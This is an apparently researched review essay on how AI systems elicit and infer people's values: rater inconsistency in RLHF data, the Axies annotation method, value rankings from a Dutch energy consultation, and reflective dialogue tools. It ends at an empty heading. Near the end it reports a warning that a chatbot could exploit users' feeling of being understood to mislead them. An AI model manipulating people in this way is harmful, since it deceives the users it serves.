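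The larger survey by Keswani and colleagues suggests that people are inconsistent in different ways. The researchers sorted participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to their sessions. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more and more on their most important characteristic. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or just tired of reading about patients. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many characteristics and changed the weights between sessions. Models trained on an individual's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the stable one. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish a legitimate change of view from fatigue using choices alone, and need to ask for reasons. But those reasons need checking too, since even the stable participants reported using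 more characteristics than their choices reflected.

To look for signs that the instability reflected real changes of mind, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third session. Those who had changed a judgment between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again. This suggests that many had not settled on a new view, although it does not show what share of the changes lasted. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. The true share of reasoned changes could be higher, because people do not always know why they changed an answer, but it was probably a minority.

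### Asking again, averaging or prompting reflection

If someone with a firm view gives an AI system two conflicting answers because one was a random error, the system should ask again and take the majority answer. For someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time.

Repeating a question helps much less when the person is nearly indifferent. If someone favors Patient A only 60% of the time, the majority of three answers favors A just 65% of the time. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged them again three days later. When they had originally found one response only slightly better, they preferred the same one again in 17 of 29 cases. A value ranking should record such a weak preference as a tie. A hospital would still need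 a defensible rule for breaking ties, because it matters to the patients who gets the kidney.

Averaging many people's answers is cheaper than questioning each person repeatedly, and it works if their errors cancel. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. In ratings of the kind companies use to train language models, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this pattern may be an artifact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.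 Even so, designers who average everyone's answers can't assume that the errors cancel.

Ghafouri and colleagues want researchers to discard inconsistent answers that have no opinion behind them, or give them less weight, and to improve the question when people are forming a preference on the spot. The two are difficult to tell apart. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting ratings to identical material, and judged that 25 had no opinion behind them and 14 were preferences formed on the spot. They decided partly by whether the material gave people anything to have an opinion about, so the greeting was bound to fall into the no-opinion group.

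Prompting reflection makes most sense when the person has noticed a new consideration, like the interviewee who reconsidered the ability to work. The system can ask what changed and record the new answer with its reason. For someone who is nearly indifferent, the same prompt may do harm, since people can construct a preference while explaining it and then appear more certain than they are. A system could reduce this risk by offering "about equal" as an answer before asking for reasons. If the person still reports a change of mind, the system could ask a disguised version of the question a week later to see whether the new answer holds.

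## Tests on recorded surveys: finding values and catching conflicts between choices and reasons

A system that asks people for their reasons needs a list of values to look for in the answers and a rule for cases where someone's reasons and choices point to different values. Researchers in the Netherlands developed both and tested them on comments that citizens wrote in two online consultations in the spring of 2020. Because the comments were already recorded, the researchers could easily try several methods on the same people, but they could not ask those people whether the results were right.

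### Drawing up a list of values

Most people find it hard to say from scratch which values matter in a decision. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, describe a more concrete way to do it. A small group of annotators reads citizens' comments one at a time and asks what value lies behind each, while a language program chooses which comments they see. The work has three stages:

1. Each annotator reads comments alone. After each one, they may add a value to their own list, with a few keywords, or reword a value that is already there. They stop when several comments in a row have added nothing new.
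2. The annotators pool their lists. The program shows them the two most similar values, and whoever named each value explains it. The group then merges the two, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them alone, and moves on to the next pair.
3. The group checks each remaining value against Schwartz's account of what values are, leaving out his requirement that they apply across situations. They also write down what a person who holds the value is trying to achieve.

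The program mainly keeps annotators from reading the same point repeatedly. It converts each comment into 768 numbers, which are similar for comments with similar meanings, and uses them to calculate the distance between any two comments. For each unread comment, it measures the distance to the nearest comment that anyone in the group has read or the nearest value that this annotator has named, whichever is closer. It then shows the annotator the comment with the largest distance. After several comments about loneliness, for example, it might show one about bankrupt restaurants.

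Six researchers who study values tried the method in two groups of three. They used 59,461 comments from the lockdown consultation and 3,221 from a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the northern Netherlands. For each topic, a researcher spent a little over an hour reading, and each group then took just under two hours to merge its members' lists of values. The groups ended up with 11 and 9 values for the lockdown and 14 and 13 for energy. One of the lockdown values was mental health, with the keywords "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress".

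Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated how useful it would be for a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. They rated the lockdown values as much more useful for lockdown decisions than for energy decisions, and the reverse for the energy values. Another 52 people, recruited online, found most of the values clear, with average ratings of 4.4 out of 5 for the lockdown values and 4.1 for the energy values. They had more trouble telling some values apart, and ranking two values means little if people cannot distinguish them. About 14% of the pairs of lockdown values and 23% of the pairs of energy values scored below the midpoint for being distinguishable.

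Liscio and colleagues also tested whether different annotators would arrive at the same values. The online participants labeled 100 comments on each topic, some using one group's list and some using the other's. The researchers concluded that the lists were consistent because every value in one list shared comments with at least one value in the other. This test is lenient, since one shared comment is enough for a value to pass. The lists also divided the same concerns differently. One group had a single energy value called fairness, while the other spread similar comments over equal opportunities and regional benefits.

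*Axies* is designed as a hybrid method, but nobody has shown that people and software do better together than people would alone. The researchers suggest comparing it with a method in which annotators work without the program, but they did not run that comparison.

Liscio and colleagues later criticized their own method in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*. They write that it involves stakeholders "only passively", because a small group of experts names the values and citizens contribute only the comments. With a larger role, residents who held the energy value "distrust", for example, might have suggested a better name for it. The value meant that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems, and it was the only one that the online participants rated below 3 for clarity.

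### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

The next step, estimating how each person ranks the values, used data from the same energy consultation. Súdwest-Fryslân wanted residents to help shape its energy policy, partly because earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance. It chose a Participatory Value Evaluation, like the one on the lockdown. *How to build a campfire?*, a 2026 paper about a similar consultation on neighborhood heating, notes that the online format attracts younger and more diverse participants than offline methods do.

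In April and May 2020, 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policy options, which the organizers had developed with 45 citizens. Participants could then give reasons for each option they had given points to. In total, 876 people wrote 3,229 reasons. The other 500, more than a third of the participants, gave none, so methods that rely on reasons cannot be applied to them.

Four annotators read the reasons and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five that appeared at least 250 times:

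- Cost-effectiveness: spending money well and avoiding waste.
- Nature and landscape: protecting the environment and the Frisian landscape.
- Leadership: having someone take charge of the energy system.
- Cooperation: residents and organizations working together.
- Self-determination: residents making and carrying out their own decisions about renewable energy.

They also dropped "necessity", which appeared 431 times, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value.

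The researchers wanted a simple demonstration, not a full account of what residents valued, but the short list affects the results. The five values account for less than half of the value labels the annotators assigned (2,098 of 4,433). The analysis treats participants who wrote only about the other 13 values as if they had mentioned none. Fairness is among the concerns left out, because the annotators split it into "equality" (113 labels) and "honesty (of distribution)" (185 labels). Neither reached 250, but together they had 298, so fairness might well have stayed on the list if the annotators had merged them.

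### Five ways to estimate a ranking

To infer values from how someone divides their points, researchers need to know which values each option serves. Liscio and colleagues record this in a value-option matrix, a table with a row for each value and a column for each option. An entry is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with the same table, in which the researchers entered a 1 wherever at least 20 reasons for an option, counted across all participants, mentioned the value.

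| Value | 1. Municipality takes the lead | 2. Residents do it themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 5. Energy storage | 6. Major supplier to the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
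| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The study compares five methods of estimating a person's ranking:

- Method C uses only choices. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to options that have a 1 in that value's row. In symbols, the score of value v is U(v) = Σ VO(v, o) × c(o), where c(o) is the number of points for option o and VO(v, o) is the entry in the table. Values with higher scores rank higher.
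- Method M uses only reasons. It counts how often each value appears in the person's reasons and ranks the values by that count.
- Method TB uses reasons to break ties. If two values have the same rank and the person mentions only one of them, that one moves ahead.
- Method MC gives reasons priority over choices. It applies when a person explains an option by one value, but a value they do not mention ranks higher. The method changes the unmentioned value's entry for that option to 0 and recalculates the scores.
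- Method MO compares a person's reasons for different options. If someone explains option 1 by leadership and option 2 by self-determination, the method changes self-determination to 0 for option 1 and leadership to 0 for option 2, then recalculates.

When a person's reason disagrees with the table, MC and MO use the reason and treat the table as wrong about that person. This follows Scheffler's account of valuing.

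The researchers also tested a combined method that applies MO, then MC, then TB. They put TB, the tie-breaker, last because it does not alter the table. They tried MO and MC in both orders and kept the order that gave better results. If they used the same human judgments to choose the order and to score the final method, as seems likely, the score is slightly too high.

### One participant, worked through

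Someone might divide their points among the six options as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20. Under method C, leadership gets the points from the first three options, 60 in total. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it gets all 100. Cooperation scores 80, nature and landscape 70, and self-determination 30. This person's ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination.

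Now suppose the person explains only the 30 points they gave to the market, writing that somebody has to take charge. An annotator labels this reason "leadership". Method M ranks leadership first and leaves the other four values tied, because the person never mentions them.

Method MC looks for unmentioned values that rank above leadership, and finds cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature. Nature already has a 0 for the market option. The other two entries change from 1 to 0, so cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points:

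| Value | Score from choices | Score after method MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Leadership moves up from fourth place to third, even though it is the only value this person mentioned. It stays behind cost-effectiveness and nature because the person did not explain the other 70 points, so the method still relies on the shared table for those. The estimate for participants who write little therefore depends heavily on reasons that other people gave.

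The corrections can only turn a 1 into a 0, which sometimes has odd effects. For example, someone might give all 100 points to energy storage and cite cooperation as the reason, although cooperation has a 0 in that column. Method MC changes the column's three 1s to 0s but can't give cooperation a 1, so all five values tie at zero. The tie-breaker then puts cooperation first. On average, the combined method changed about five of the table's 21 ones to zeros. The researchers warn that repeating the corrections over several consultations could leave too few ones to work with.

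The published algorithm for MC also differs from its description. According to the text, the method applies only to values that the person does not mention in any reason, but the algorithm does not check for this. If someone explained the market option by both leadership and cost-effectiveness, the algorithm could delete cost-effectiveness from that option merely because that value ranked higher. The two versions give the same result for the participant in the table above, who mentioned only one value.

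### When silence counts as conflict

Liscio and colleagues measure how strongly a person's choices and reasons conflict by calculating the Kemeny distance between the rankings from methods C and M. For each pair of values, the distance increases by 2 if the rankings put the pair in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking has a tie, and 0 if they agree. The formula is ½ Σ |x(j, k) − y(j, k)|, summed over all ordered pairs of values, where x(j, k) is 1 if the first ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if they tie, and y(j, k) is the same for the second ranking. Five values form ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

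For the participant who mentioned only leadership, the distance between the ranking from choices and the ranking from reasons is 12. Three values rank above leadership according to the choices and below it according to the reasons, which adds 6. Both rankings place leadership above self-determination. The choices order each of the other six pairs, which do not involve leadership, while the reasons leave them tied, which adds another 6. After method MC makes its correction, the distance from the reasons is 9, made up of two reversed pairs and five ties.

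Half of the original 12 points therefore come from things this person did not write. They didn't mention cooperation or nature, perhaps because they had explained only one option, so they never said the two were equally important to them.

A person who mentions none of the five values has a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. Someone whose writing produces a complete ranking but contradicts their choices on three pairs has a distance of 6. By this measure, the person who mentioned no values is more conflicted. Counting only reversed pairs would avoid this problem.

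In the real data, the average distance was 8.0, with a standard deviation of 3.5. These figures come from the human annotators' labels, so software misreadings did not contribute to them. The 876 participants had an average of 2.4 labels each for the five values, so on average they left at least half of the values unmentioned, which almost certainly contributed to the distance. Liscio and colleagues don't report how much of the distance came from ties and how much from reversals, so the 8.0 doesn't measure how often people's reasons contradict their choices.

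### Comparing the estimates with human judgments

Two people who knew the consultation judged how well the methods worked. They read a participant's points and written reasons, then decided which of two values that person ranked higher. They could also answer "equal" or "I do not know". The researchers did not explain the methods to them, and chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. The judges made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281.

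Both judges gave a definite answer on 269 comparisons, but they agreed on only 122 of them, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The main result covers only the 122 comparisons on which the judges agreed. On these, the combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as method C, which uses choices alone. Method M, which uses reasons alone, and method MC both did almost as well as the combined method. Method MO did slightly worse than method C.

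The figure of 2.64 is high partly because method C did badly. Method C matched at most 46 of the 122 judgments (38%), and that assumes the combined method matched all of them. Picking one of the three possible answers at random would match about a third, so the choices contributed very little on these comparisons. The researchers had selected pairs on which the methods disagreed, so these shares do not show how often each method is right in general.

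The starting table causes much of the problem. Options 1 and 2 have a 1 in every row, so points for them raise all five scores equally and cannot affect the ranking. On average, those two options received just over half of all points. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so under method C it comes first, or ties for first, for everyone. Cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does, so leadership can never rank above it, and self-determination can never rank above nature for the same reason. In six of the ten pairs of values, only one of the two can ever rank ahead, however people divide their points.

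The annotators' counts contain more information than the table. Of the reasons for letting residents do it themselves, 305 mention self-determination and 29 mention nature, but the two values count equally in the table because both pass the threshold of 20. A resident who gives all 100 points to that option therefore gets a five-way tie between values. If the researchers had weighted each entry by how often people mentioned the value, choices might have done considerably better. The comparison shows that reasons improve on this way of reading choices, but it doesn't show that choices reveal little about values.

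The judges' task also favored methods that use reasons. The judges knew only the participants' points and what they had written, so a person who wrote about leadership was bound to look like someone who values leadership. In the choice blindness experiments, people gave convincing reasons for answers that were not theirs, and a reader would have had no way to notice. The test shows that the combined method's estimates of a participant's values roughly match an outside judge's, but it doesn't establish whether the judge is right. The two judges disagreed in more than half of the comparisons they shared.

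The choice of method can change what a municipality concludes about its residents' values. Averaged over all participants, leadership ranks last under method C, fourth under the combined method and first under method M. Method M and the combined method matched the judges about equally well, so officials cannot tell from this test which of their two rankings to believe. The high rank under method M may be partly due to the wording of the consultation. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from reasons for the option in which "the municipality takes the lead", and some participants may simply have repeated the phrase.

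### Choosing whom to question

Organizers of a consultation with thousands of participants cannot ask everyone to check their results. Liscio and colleagues propose starting with the people whose choices and reasons are furthest apart by the Kemeny distance, on the assumption that the largest conflicts indicate the worst errors. Correcting a wrong label also helps other participants, because the language program learns from the correction and interprets their reasons more accurately.

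For the test, the researchers used RobBERT, a Dutch language model far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. After training on labeled reasons, it reached an F1 score of 0.64. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. Machine-translating the reasons into English and using two English models gave almost the same result (0.65).

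The researchers then measured how much labeling errors changed the value rankings. Rankings based on the program's labels differed from those based on the annotators' labels by an average of 1.88 on the Kemeny scale, which is less than one reversed pair. That is encouraging, but the program had been trained on these same reasons and their correct labels, so it would probably make more errors with new participants.

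To compare ways of choosing participants, the researchers hid most of the labels and revealed them in rounds. They started with the labels of 10% of the available participants. In each round, they added the 39 participants with the largest distances, retrained the program and estimated everyone's rankings again. They compared this with adding 39 participants at random and with a standard machine learning technique that reveals the labels the program is least certain about, regardless of who wrote the reasons.

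With all three approaches, the program improved quickly and came close to its best performance after training on about 30% of the reasons. Choosing the most inconsistent participants did no better than choosing at random. With about 15% of the reasons, the standard technique produced slightly worse value rankings than the other two, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

One explanation that Liscio and colleagues suggest is that large distances were so common in this survey that they were little help in choosing whom to ask. A more specific explanation is that people who wrote few reasons had many ties, which the measure turned into large distances. In every round, the strategy therefore picked people who had written fewer reasons than average. They had less to correct, so the program learned less from each of them. The researchers plotted their results against the number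 of reasons used for training. If they had plotted them against the number of people questioned, the strategy might have looked worse than random selection.

Whenever the procedure called for asking a participant, the computer instead looked up the label that an annotator had assigned in the original study. The test therefore assumes that participants would describe their own reasons exactly as the annotators did. It also covers only the first half of the proposal, the correction of labels. No participant had the chance to reflect on a real conflict and change their points or reasons.

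The result is therefore evidence about training a language program, not about resolving people's inconsistencies. People with large conflicts could still be the right ones to approach for reflection, provided the conflicts are real. Someone whose reasons reverse the order implied by their choices could be asked about that reversal, while someone who wrote a single sentence mainly needs to be invited to say more. The researchers suggest variations that fit this distinction, such as approaching the people with the most ties or letting participants correct their estimated rankings directly.

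A live system would also need to recognize values that count against a choice. The annotators recorded a value only when it supported the option in question. Someone who accepts large wind farms "even though they spoil the view" cares about the landscape but has chosen against it. The software would miss that value if it ignored the remark, and would wrongly infer that wind farms benefit the landscape if it counted the remark as support for them.

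### Large language models as readers of values

RobBERT needed thousands of labeled reasons before it could recognize five values. A large language model can try the same task from instructions alone, which would save a municipality most of the labeling. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 reasons from the Frisian consultation, using Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters.

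First, five computer science students labeled each reason using 54 general values adapted from Schwartz, which the researchers combined into 20 broader ones. The students agreed on the values barely more often than by chance (kappa 0.0144). They had understood the texts, since they agreed fairly well on what the reasons were about (0.514). With so little agreement on values, there is no single set of correct labels to score a model against.

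Dobrinoiu and colleagues therefore asked the model to predict how each student would label a reason. With instructions alone, its average F1 score was 0.217. When they also showed it how the student had described the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of that reason and nine similar ones, the average rose to about 0.35. The best result, 0.444, was for a student who knew more about value theory than the others and may have labeled more systematically.

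These scores are much lower than RobBERT's 0.64, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. RobBERT's task had only five values, and its training labels came from a team that had discussed its list of values. The study also has limited bearing on consultations because it shows how a model can adapt to the person reading a comment. A municipality wants to know what the writer meant, and when trained readers disagree this much, the obvious way to find out is to ask the writer.

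People agree more when the task is simpler. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 annotators read short Russian texts and had to pick the single most prominent of Schwartz's ten values, whereas the students could choose several or none. Two annotators read each of the 1,000 texts, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of .582. However, two language models had already agreed on the main value of every text, so the collection probably contained fewer unclear cases than a set of citizens' comments would.

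Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, ran a much larger test on sentences from English news articles and political manifestos. The models had to detect 19 values, and about half of the sentences expressed none. A small model trained on labeled sentences did best, with an F1 score of .314 averaged over the 19 values. The best large model, with 123 billion parameters, reached .241. Yeste and Rosso call the large models' scores a floor because those models received only instructions, with no labeled examples. The large models were also from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

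Some of the difficulty comes from texts that give little context. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to sustain its standard of living. Given only that sentence, the small model labelled the minister's value as care for others. Given the rest of the article and some definitions of values as well, it chose the security of society, as the human annotators had. A comment in a consultation may be a single sentence with no surrounding article, but the software has a record of which option the comment explains and could use that as a clue.

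Yeste and Rosso discourage using such tools to profile individuals. They intend the tools for studying patterns across many texts, with a person interpreting the results. Estimating a value ranking for each participant goes against that advice, unless participants can see and correct their own ranking.

Researchers are already building on the Frisian estimates, which no participant has checked. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) used the estimated rankings and value-option tables of all 876 participants to group people with similar values. They suggest that a municipality could use such groups to offer different policies in different areas, or that campaigners could use them to target voters. Errors in the estimates would then affect which policies people get or which messages they see.

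A consultation can rely less on inferring values if it also asks about them directly. In the neighborhood heating consultation in *How to build a campfire?* (2026), residents could prioritize eight values, including cost savings, equality and freedom of choice, as well as choose among policies. Direct answers have the weaknesses of any questionnaire, but they come from the participant, and a large gap between them and an estimated ranking would be a good reason to ask that person about the difference.

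Participants can also judge the estimates. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from casual conversations and charted them. Its ratings correlated moderately (about .58) with people's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire. Participants then compared the model's chart with one based on their questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which. Three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and a quarter preferred the model's.

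## Small user studies: clarifying values in dialogue with a language model

When trained readers cannot agree on which value a person's comment expresses, researchers can use software to ask the person. Researchers in Delft were planning such tools before language models could hold a conversation. In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) asked six people to spend a week photographing what was important to them at work and at home. The participants labeled their pictures online, filled in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and then discussed the pictures in an interview.

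The three methods mostly identified the same values, but the pictures also connected them to situations. One manager photographed a traffic jam because being alone in the car was a welcome chance to relax. For another participant, the questionnaire identified only two important values, while the interview added efficiency, health and challenge. Value preferences were harder to obtain. Few participants mentioned giving up one thing for another or reflected on how their values influenced what they did. Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that people need guidance to reflect. They designed a phone app for recording important moments as they happen and a website for thinking them over with a designer, but had not yet tested a finished version with users.

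### How Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment works

A language model can offer such guidance by responding to what a person has just written. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It helps someone work out what a value such as respect means in one setting, and then predicts how that person would judge new cases. It does not produce a value ranking.

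In their first study, the setting was a simple computer game. Four characters share a grid of 36 squares, and each owns an orchard of nine. A blue character moves around collecting apples, and the user has to decide whether it treats the others respectfully. The dialogue has five steps:

1. The system sorts a large collection of recorded games into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical game from each group, so that the user sees varied behavior.
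2. The user says whether the blue character was respectful in each game and explains why in one to three sentences.
3. A language model reads the explanations and guesses which features of the behavior the user is relying on. It also suggests others. For example, it might guess that the user cares about whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggest considering whether it picks up garbage.
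4. The user says whether the guess is right and whether the suggested features matter. If their view has changed, they explain the first games again, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the view is stable.
5. The system predicts the user's verdict on games they have not seen, and asks about the one where its prediction is least certain. It adds the answer to its record and repeats this until no prediction is too uncertain.

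For step 5, the language model gives each game a probability of being respectful (aligned with the user's value) and a probability of being disrespectful (misaligned). The uncertainty is U = 1 − |p(aligned) − p(misaligned)|. Suppose the blue character enters a neighbor's orchard to clear away garbage, and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The uncertainty is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the character takes the neighbor's apples instead, and the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.97, the uncertainty is 0.06. The system would ask about the garbage game because its uncertainty is higher.

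The formula measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions, which may differ from the person's own uncertainty. A participant might find the case of the stolen apples difficult because the neighbor had stolen some first. If the model's prediction for that case had low uncertainty, the participant would not get a question about it.

### Twenty-one definitions of respect

Blair and colleagues tried the system with 21 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada, most of them in their twenties. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average. Each person then labeled the same 50 games as respectful or disrespectful, which took another 14 minutes, and gave a short interview.

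Participants agreed only modestly on the labels, with a kappa of 0.336. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a longer account of the same studies, lists 12 features that people used to define respect. One participant cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features. Some people thought that entering a neighbor's orchard was acceptable if the neighbor had done it first, and some cared whether the owner was away. On a questionnaire, these people could all have given respect the same high rating without agreeing on what it required.

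The second study used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Nine people decided whether a car that could not avoid an accident should stay on course or swerve, when each choice would harm different pedestrians or passengers. They agreed somewhat more (kappa 0.460). Eight considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether the pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

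The researchers tested the predictions against 20 of each person's 50 labels. They compared the full system with a version that lacked the reflective part of the dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labeled cases per person. One kind of network learned from a single participant's labels and the other from everyone's.

| Method | Respect in the orchards | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
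| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Dialogue without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone | 48% | 77% |

The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful games, so guessing would score about 50% in either study. With reflection, predictions improved by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). A 12-point gain is two or three more correct predictions out of 20 per person. The second result is much less certain because it comes from nine people, and its lopsided interval suggests that a few of them may have had very large gains.

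The system needed only four examples per person for the orchards and six for the driving dilemmas. It beat networks that had learned from 30 examples in the orchard study, but the networks did better in the driving study. Labeling may also have taken participants less time there, since they labeled dilemmas at a rate of about 30 in seven minutes, while the dialogue took 18 minutes. If someone's judgments follow a fairly regular pattern, collecting more of them may work better than a conversation.

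Blair and colleagues take the shared network's failure in the orchard study as evidence that people define respect differently. The interviews and the list of features support this conclusion better than the network's failure does. Participants agreed more often than they would by chance, so a network that had learned the majority's view should have scored above 50%. The network may have failed because it had too few games to learn from. Its 630 labels probably covered only 30 different games, since everyone labeled the same ones.

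### Clarified or changed?

The researchers conclude that structured reflection helps people communicate their values. Several participants in the orchard study said they began with simple definitions, often about boundaries, and refined them as they saw more examples. The paper names five who reconsidered or clarified their definition in response to the system's suggestions. Others kept their views, and one person in the driving study reported following the same rules throughout. Another relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" for the three or four hardest dilemmas.

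The accuracy gain does not show whether the dialogue clarified participants' values or changed them, because they labeled the test cases only after the dialogue. Suppose a participant first says that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The system suggests considering garbage, she agrees, and she then judges the 50 games partly by who picks up garbage. A model given the whole conversation will predict her labels better than one given only her first explanations. The improvement would be the same whether she had always cared about garbage or had adopted the idea a few minutes earlier.

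The comparison without reflection does not solve this problem. According to the 2024 account, it used the same participants' explanations from before the reflective step, not a separate group's answers, so everyone whose labels the researchers tried to predict had heard the system's suggestions. According to the 2025 account, however, the comparison also used examples chosen in step 5. If the 2024 account is correct, the full system may have benefited from an extra explained case as well as the reflection.

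Some evidence suggests that persuasion was not the main cause of the gain. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back to explain the initial examples again, yet predictions still improved in the second study. Confirming or correcting the model's guess could improve its predictions even if the person's view stayed the same. However, people may have changed their minds without going back, or while labeling the 50 cases. One participant in the driving study noticed that new factors were needed as more cases came up.

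The studies also do not show that anyone's view became stable. To save time, the researchers allowed each participant only one return to the initial examples and one round of questions about uncertain cases. Other work suggests people may need more. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) tested a tool for defining what makes an AI system fair and found that its 18 participants frequently moved back and forth between parts of their definitions. Blair and colleagues also report no follow-up weeks later and no measure of how consistently people labeled the same case twice. Without that consistency measure, we cannot tell how far a score of 68% is from the best any system could achieve.

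A better experiment would give different suggestions to different people at random. If people then judged by whichever example they had heard, such as garbage or stolen apples, the suggestions would be shaping their definitions. This is worth checking because *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a short chat with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities. Some designers consider such influence part of the purpose. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people construct preferences they do not yet have, and tests the idea on people choosing a sweater. Showing someone different necklines is fairly harmless, but who chose the examples matters much more when they concern moral values.

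### Asking people what a pattern means

In step 3 of Blair and colleagues' system, the language model infers a person's reasons from a pattern in their judgments. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) studied how many different reasons can lie behind one pattern, using an agent that helps people think through major life decisions. The agent sorts a person's thoughts into feelings and values, practical circumstances, and past experience. It scores each group by adding the number of separate thoughts to the number of times the person expanded on them.

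Someone considering a move abroad might mention four practical matters and expand on them three times, for a score of 7, but mention feelings only once. The agent would normally assume that this person was neglecting their feelings and change the subject to them. For the study, the researchers made it pause, describe the imbalance, and ask why it might exist and what the person wanted to discuss next.

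Sixty-two people who were facing real decisions answered these questions at 232 points in their conversations. They rejected the agent's description only nine times, but they explained the imbalances in different ways. In 64 cases, they had deliberately focused on what they thought most important. In 46, they recognized a personal tendency, such as rationalizing negative emotions instead of confronting them. In 32, they named an emotion or need as the cause, and in 16 they could give no reason. Even when the agent's scores for two conversations looked similar, the explanations often differed.

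Someone with good reason to focus on money does not need steering toward feelings, but someone who is avoiding feelings might. Asking for the reason first lets the agent treat the two differently, though the answers are an imperfect guide because people can invent a respectable reason for a habit. The categories are also somewhat uncertain, because one researcher assigned them and four language models that repeated the work agreed with her only moderately (kappas of 0.42 to 0.50).

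### Planning care at the end of life

*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that helps people in Taiwan decide which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. One chatbot interviews users about their values and asks follow-up questions when an answer lacks detail. A second answers medical questions, and a third reviews the consequences of each option.

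The researchers based the interview on hospital consultations. A social worker had told them about a patient who said nothing during a consultation and chose every treatment. The family was shocked, kept asking questions afterward and learned that the patient wished to die with dignity. The patient then changed the decision. The social worker thought the questions had uncovered an existing wish, though an outsider could not rule out that the family's reaction had influenced that wish.

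Twelve people aged 26 to 73 used parts of the website with the chatbots and parts without them. They wrote an average of 358 words with the chatbots and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred the chatbot version overall. They also rated it better for exploring their values, though two people disagreed. One liked seeing all the questions at once, and the other felt pressed to reply quickly and had more "internal dialogue and reflection" without the chatbot. A third person said the chatbots had lowered their confidence by showing them how little they understood their options. That may have been useful to learn, even though it would count against the system if confidence were the measure.

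One participant decided to refuse all treatments after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. They said they would probably have accepted everything without that information. The new information can explain this change of stance, which is not evidence that the person's values changed. The study measured only how people felt about the process, not whether their final decisions matched their values.

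Feeling understood by a system is weak evidence that it understands you. In *AI and My Values*, a language model inferred 20 people's values from a month of casual chats, and 13 of them came away convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model had systematically overestimated how much participants cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. The researchers warn that a chatbot could use people's feeling of being understood to mislead them.

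### Turning values into rules for an AI system

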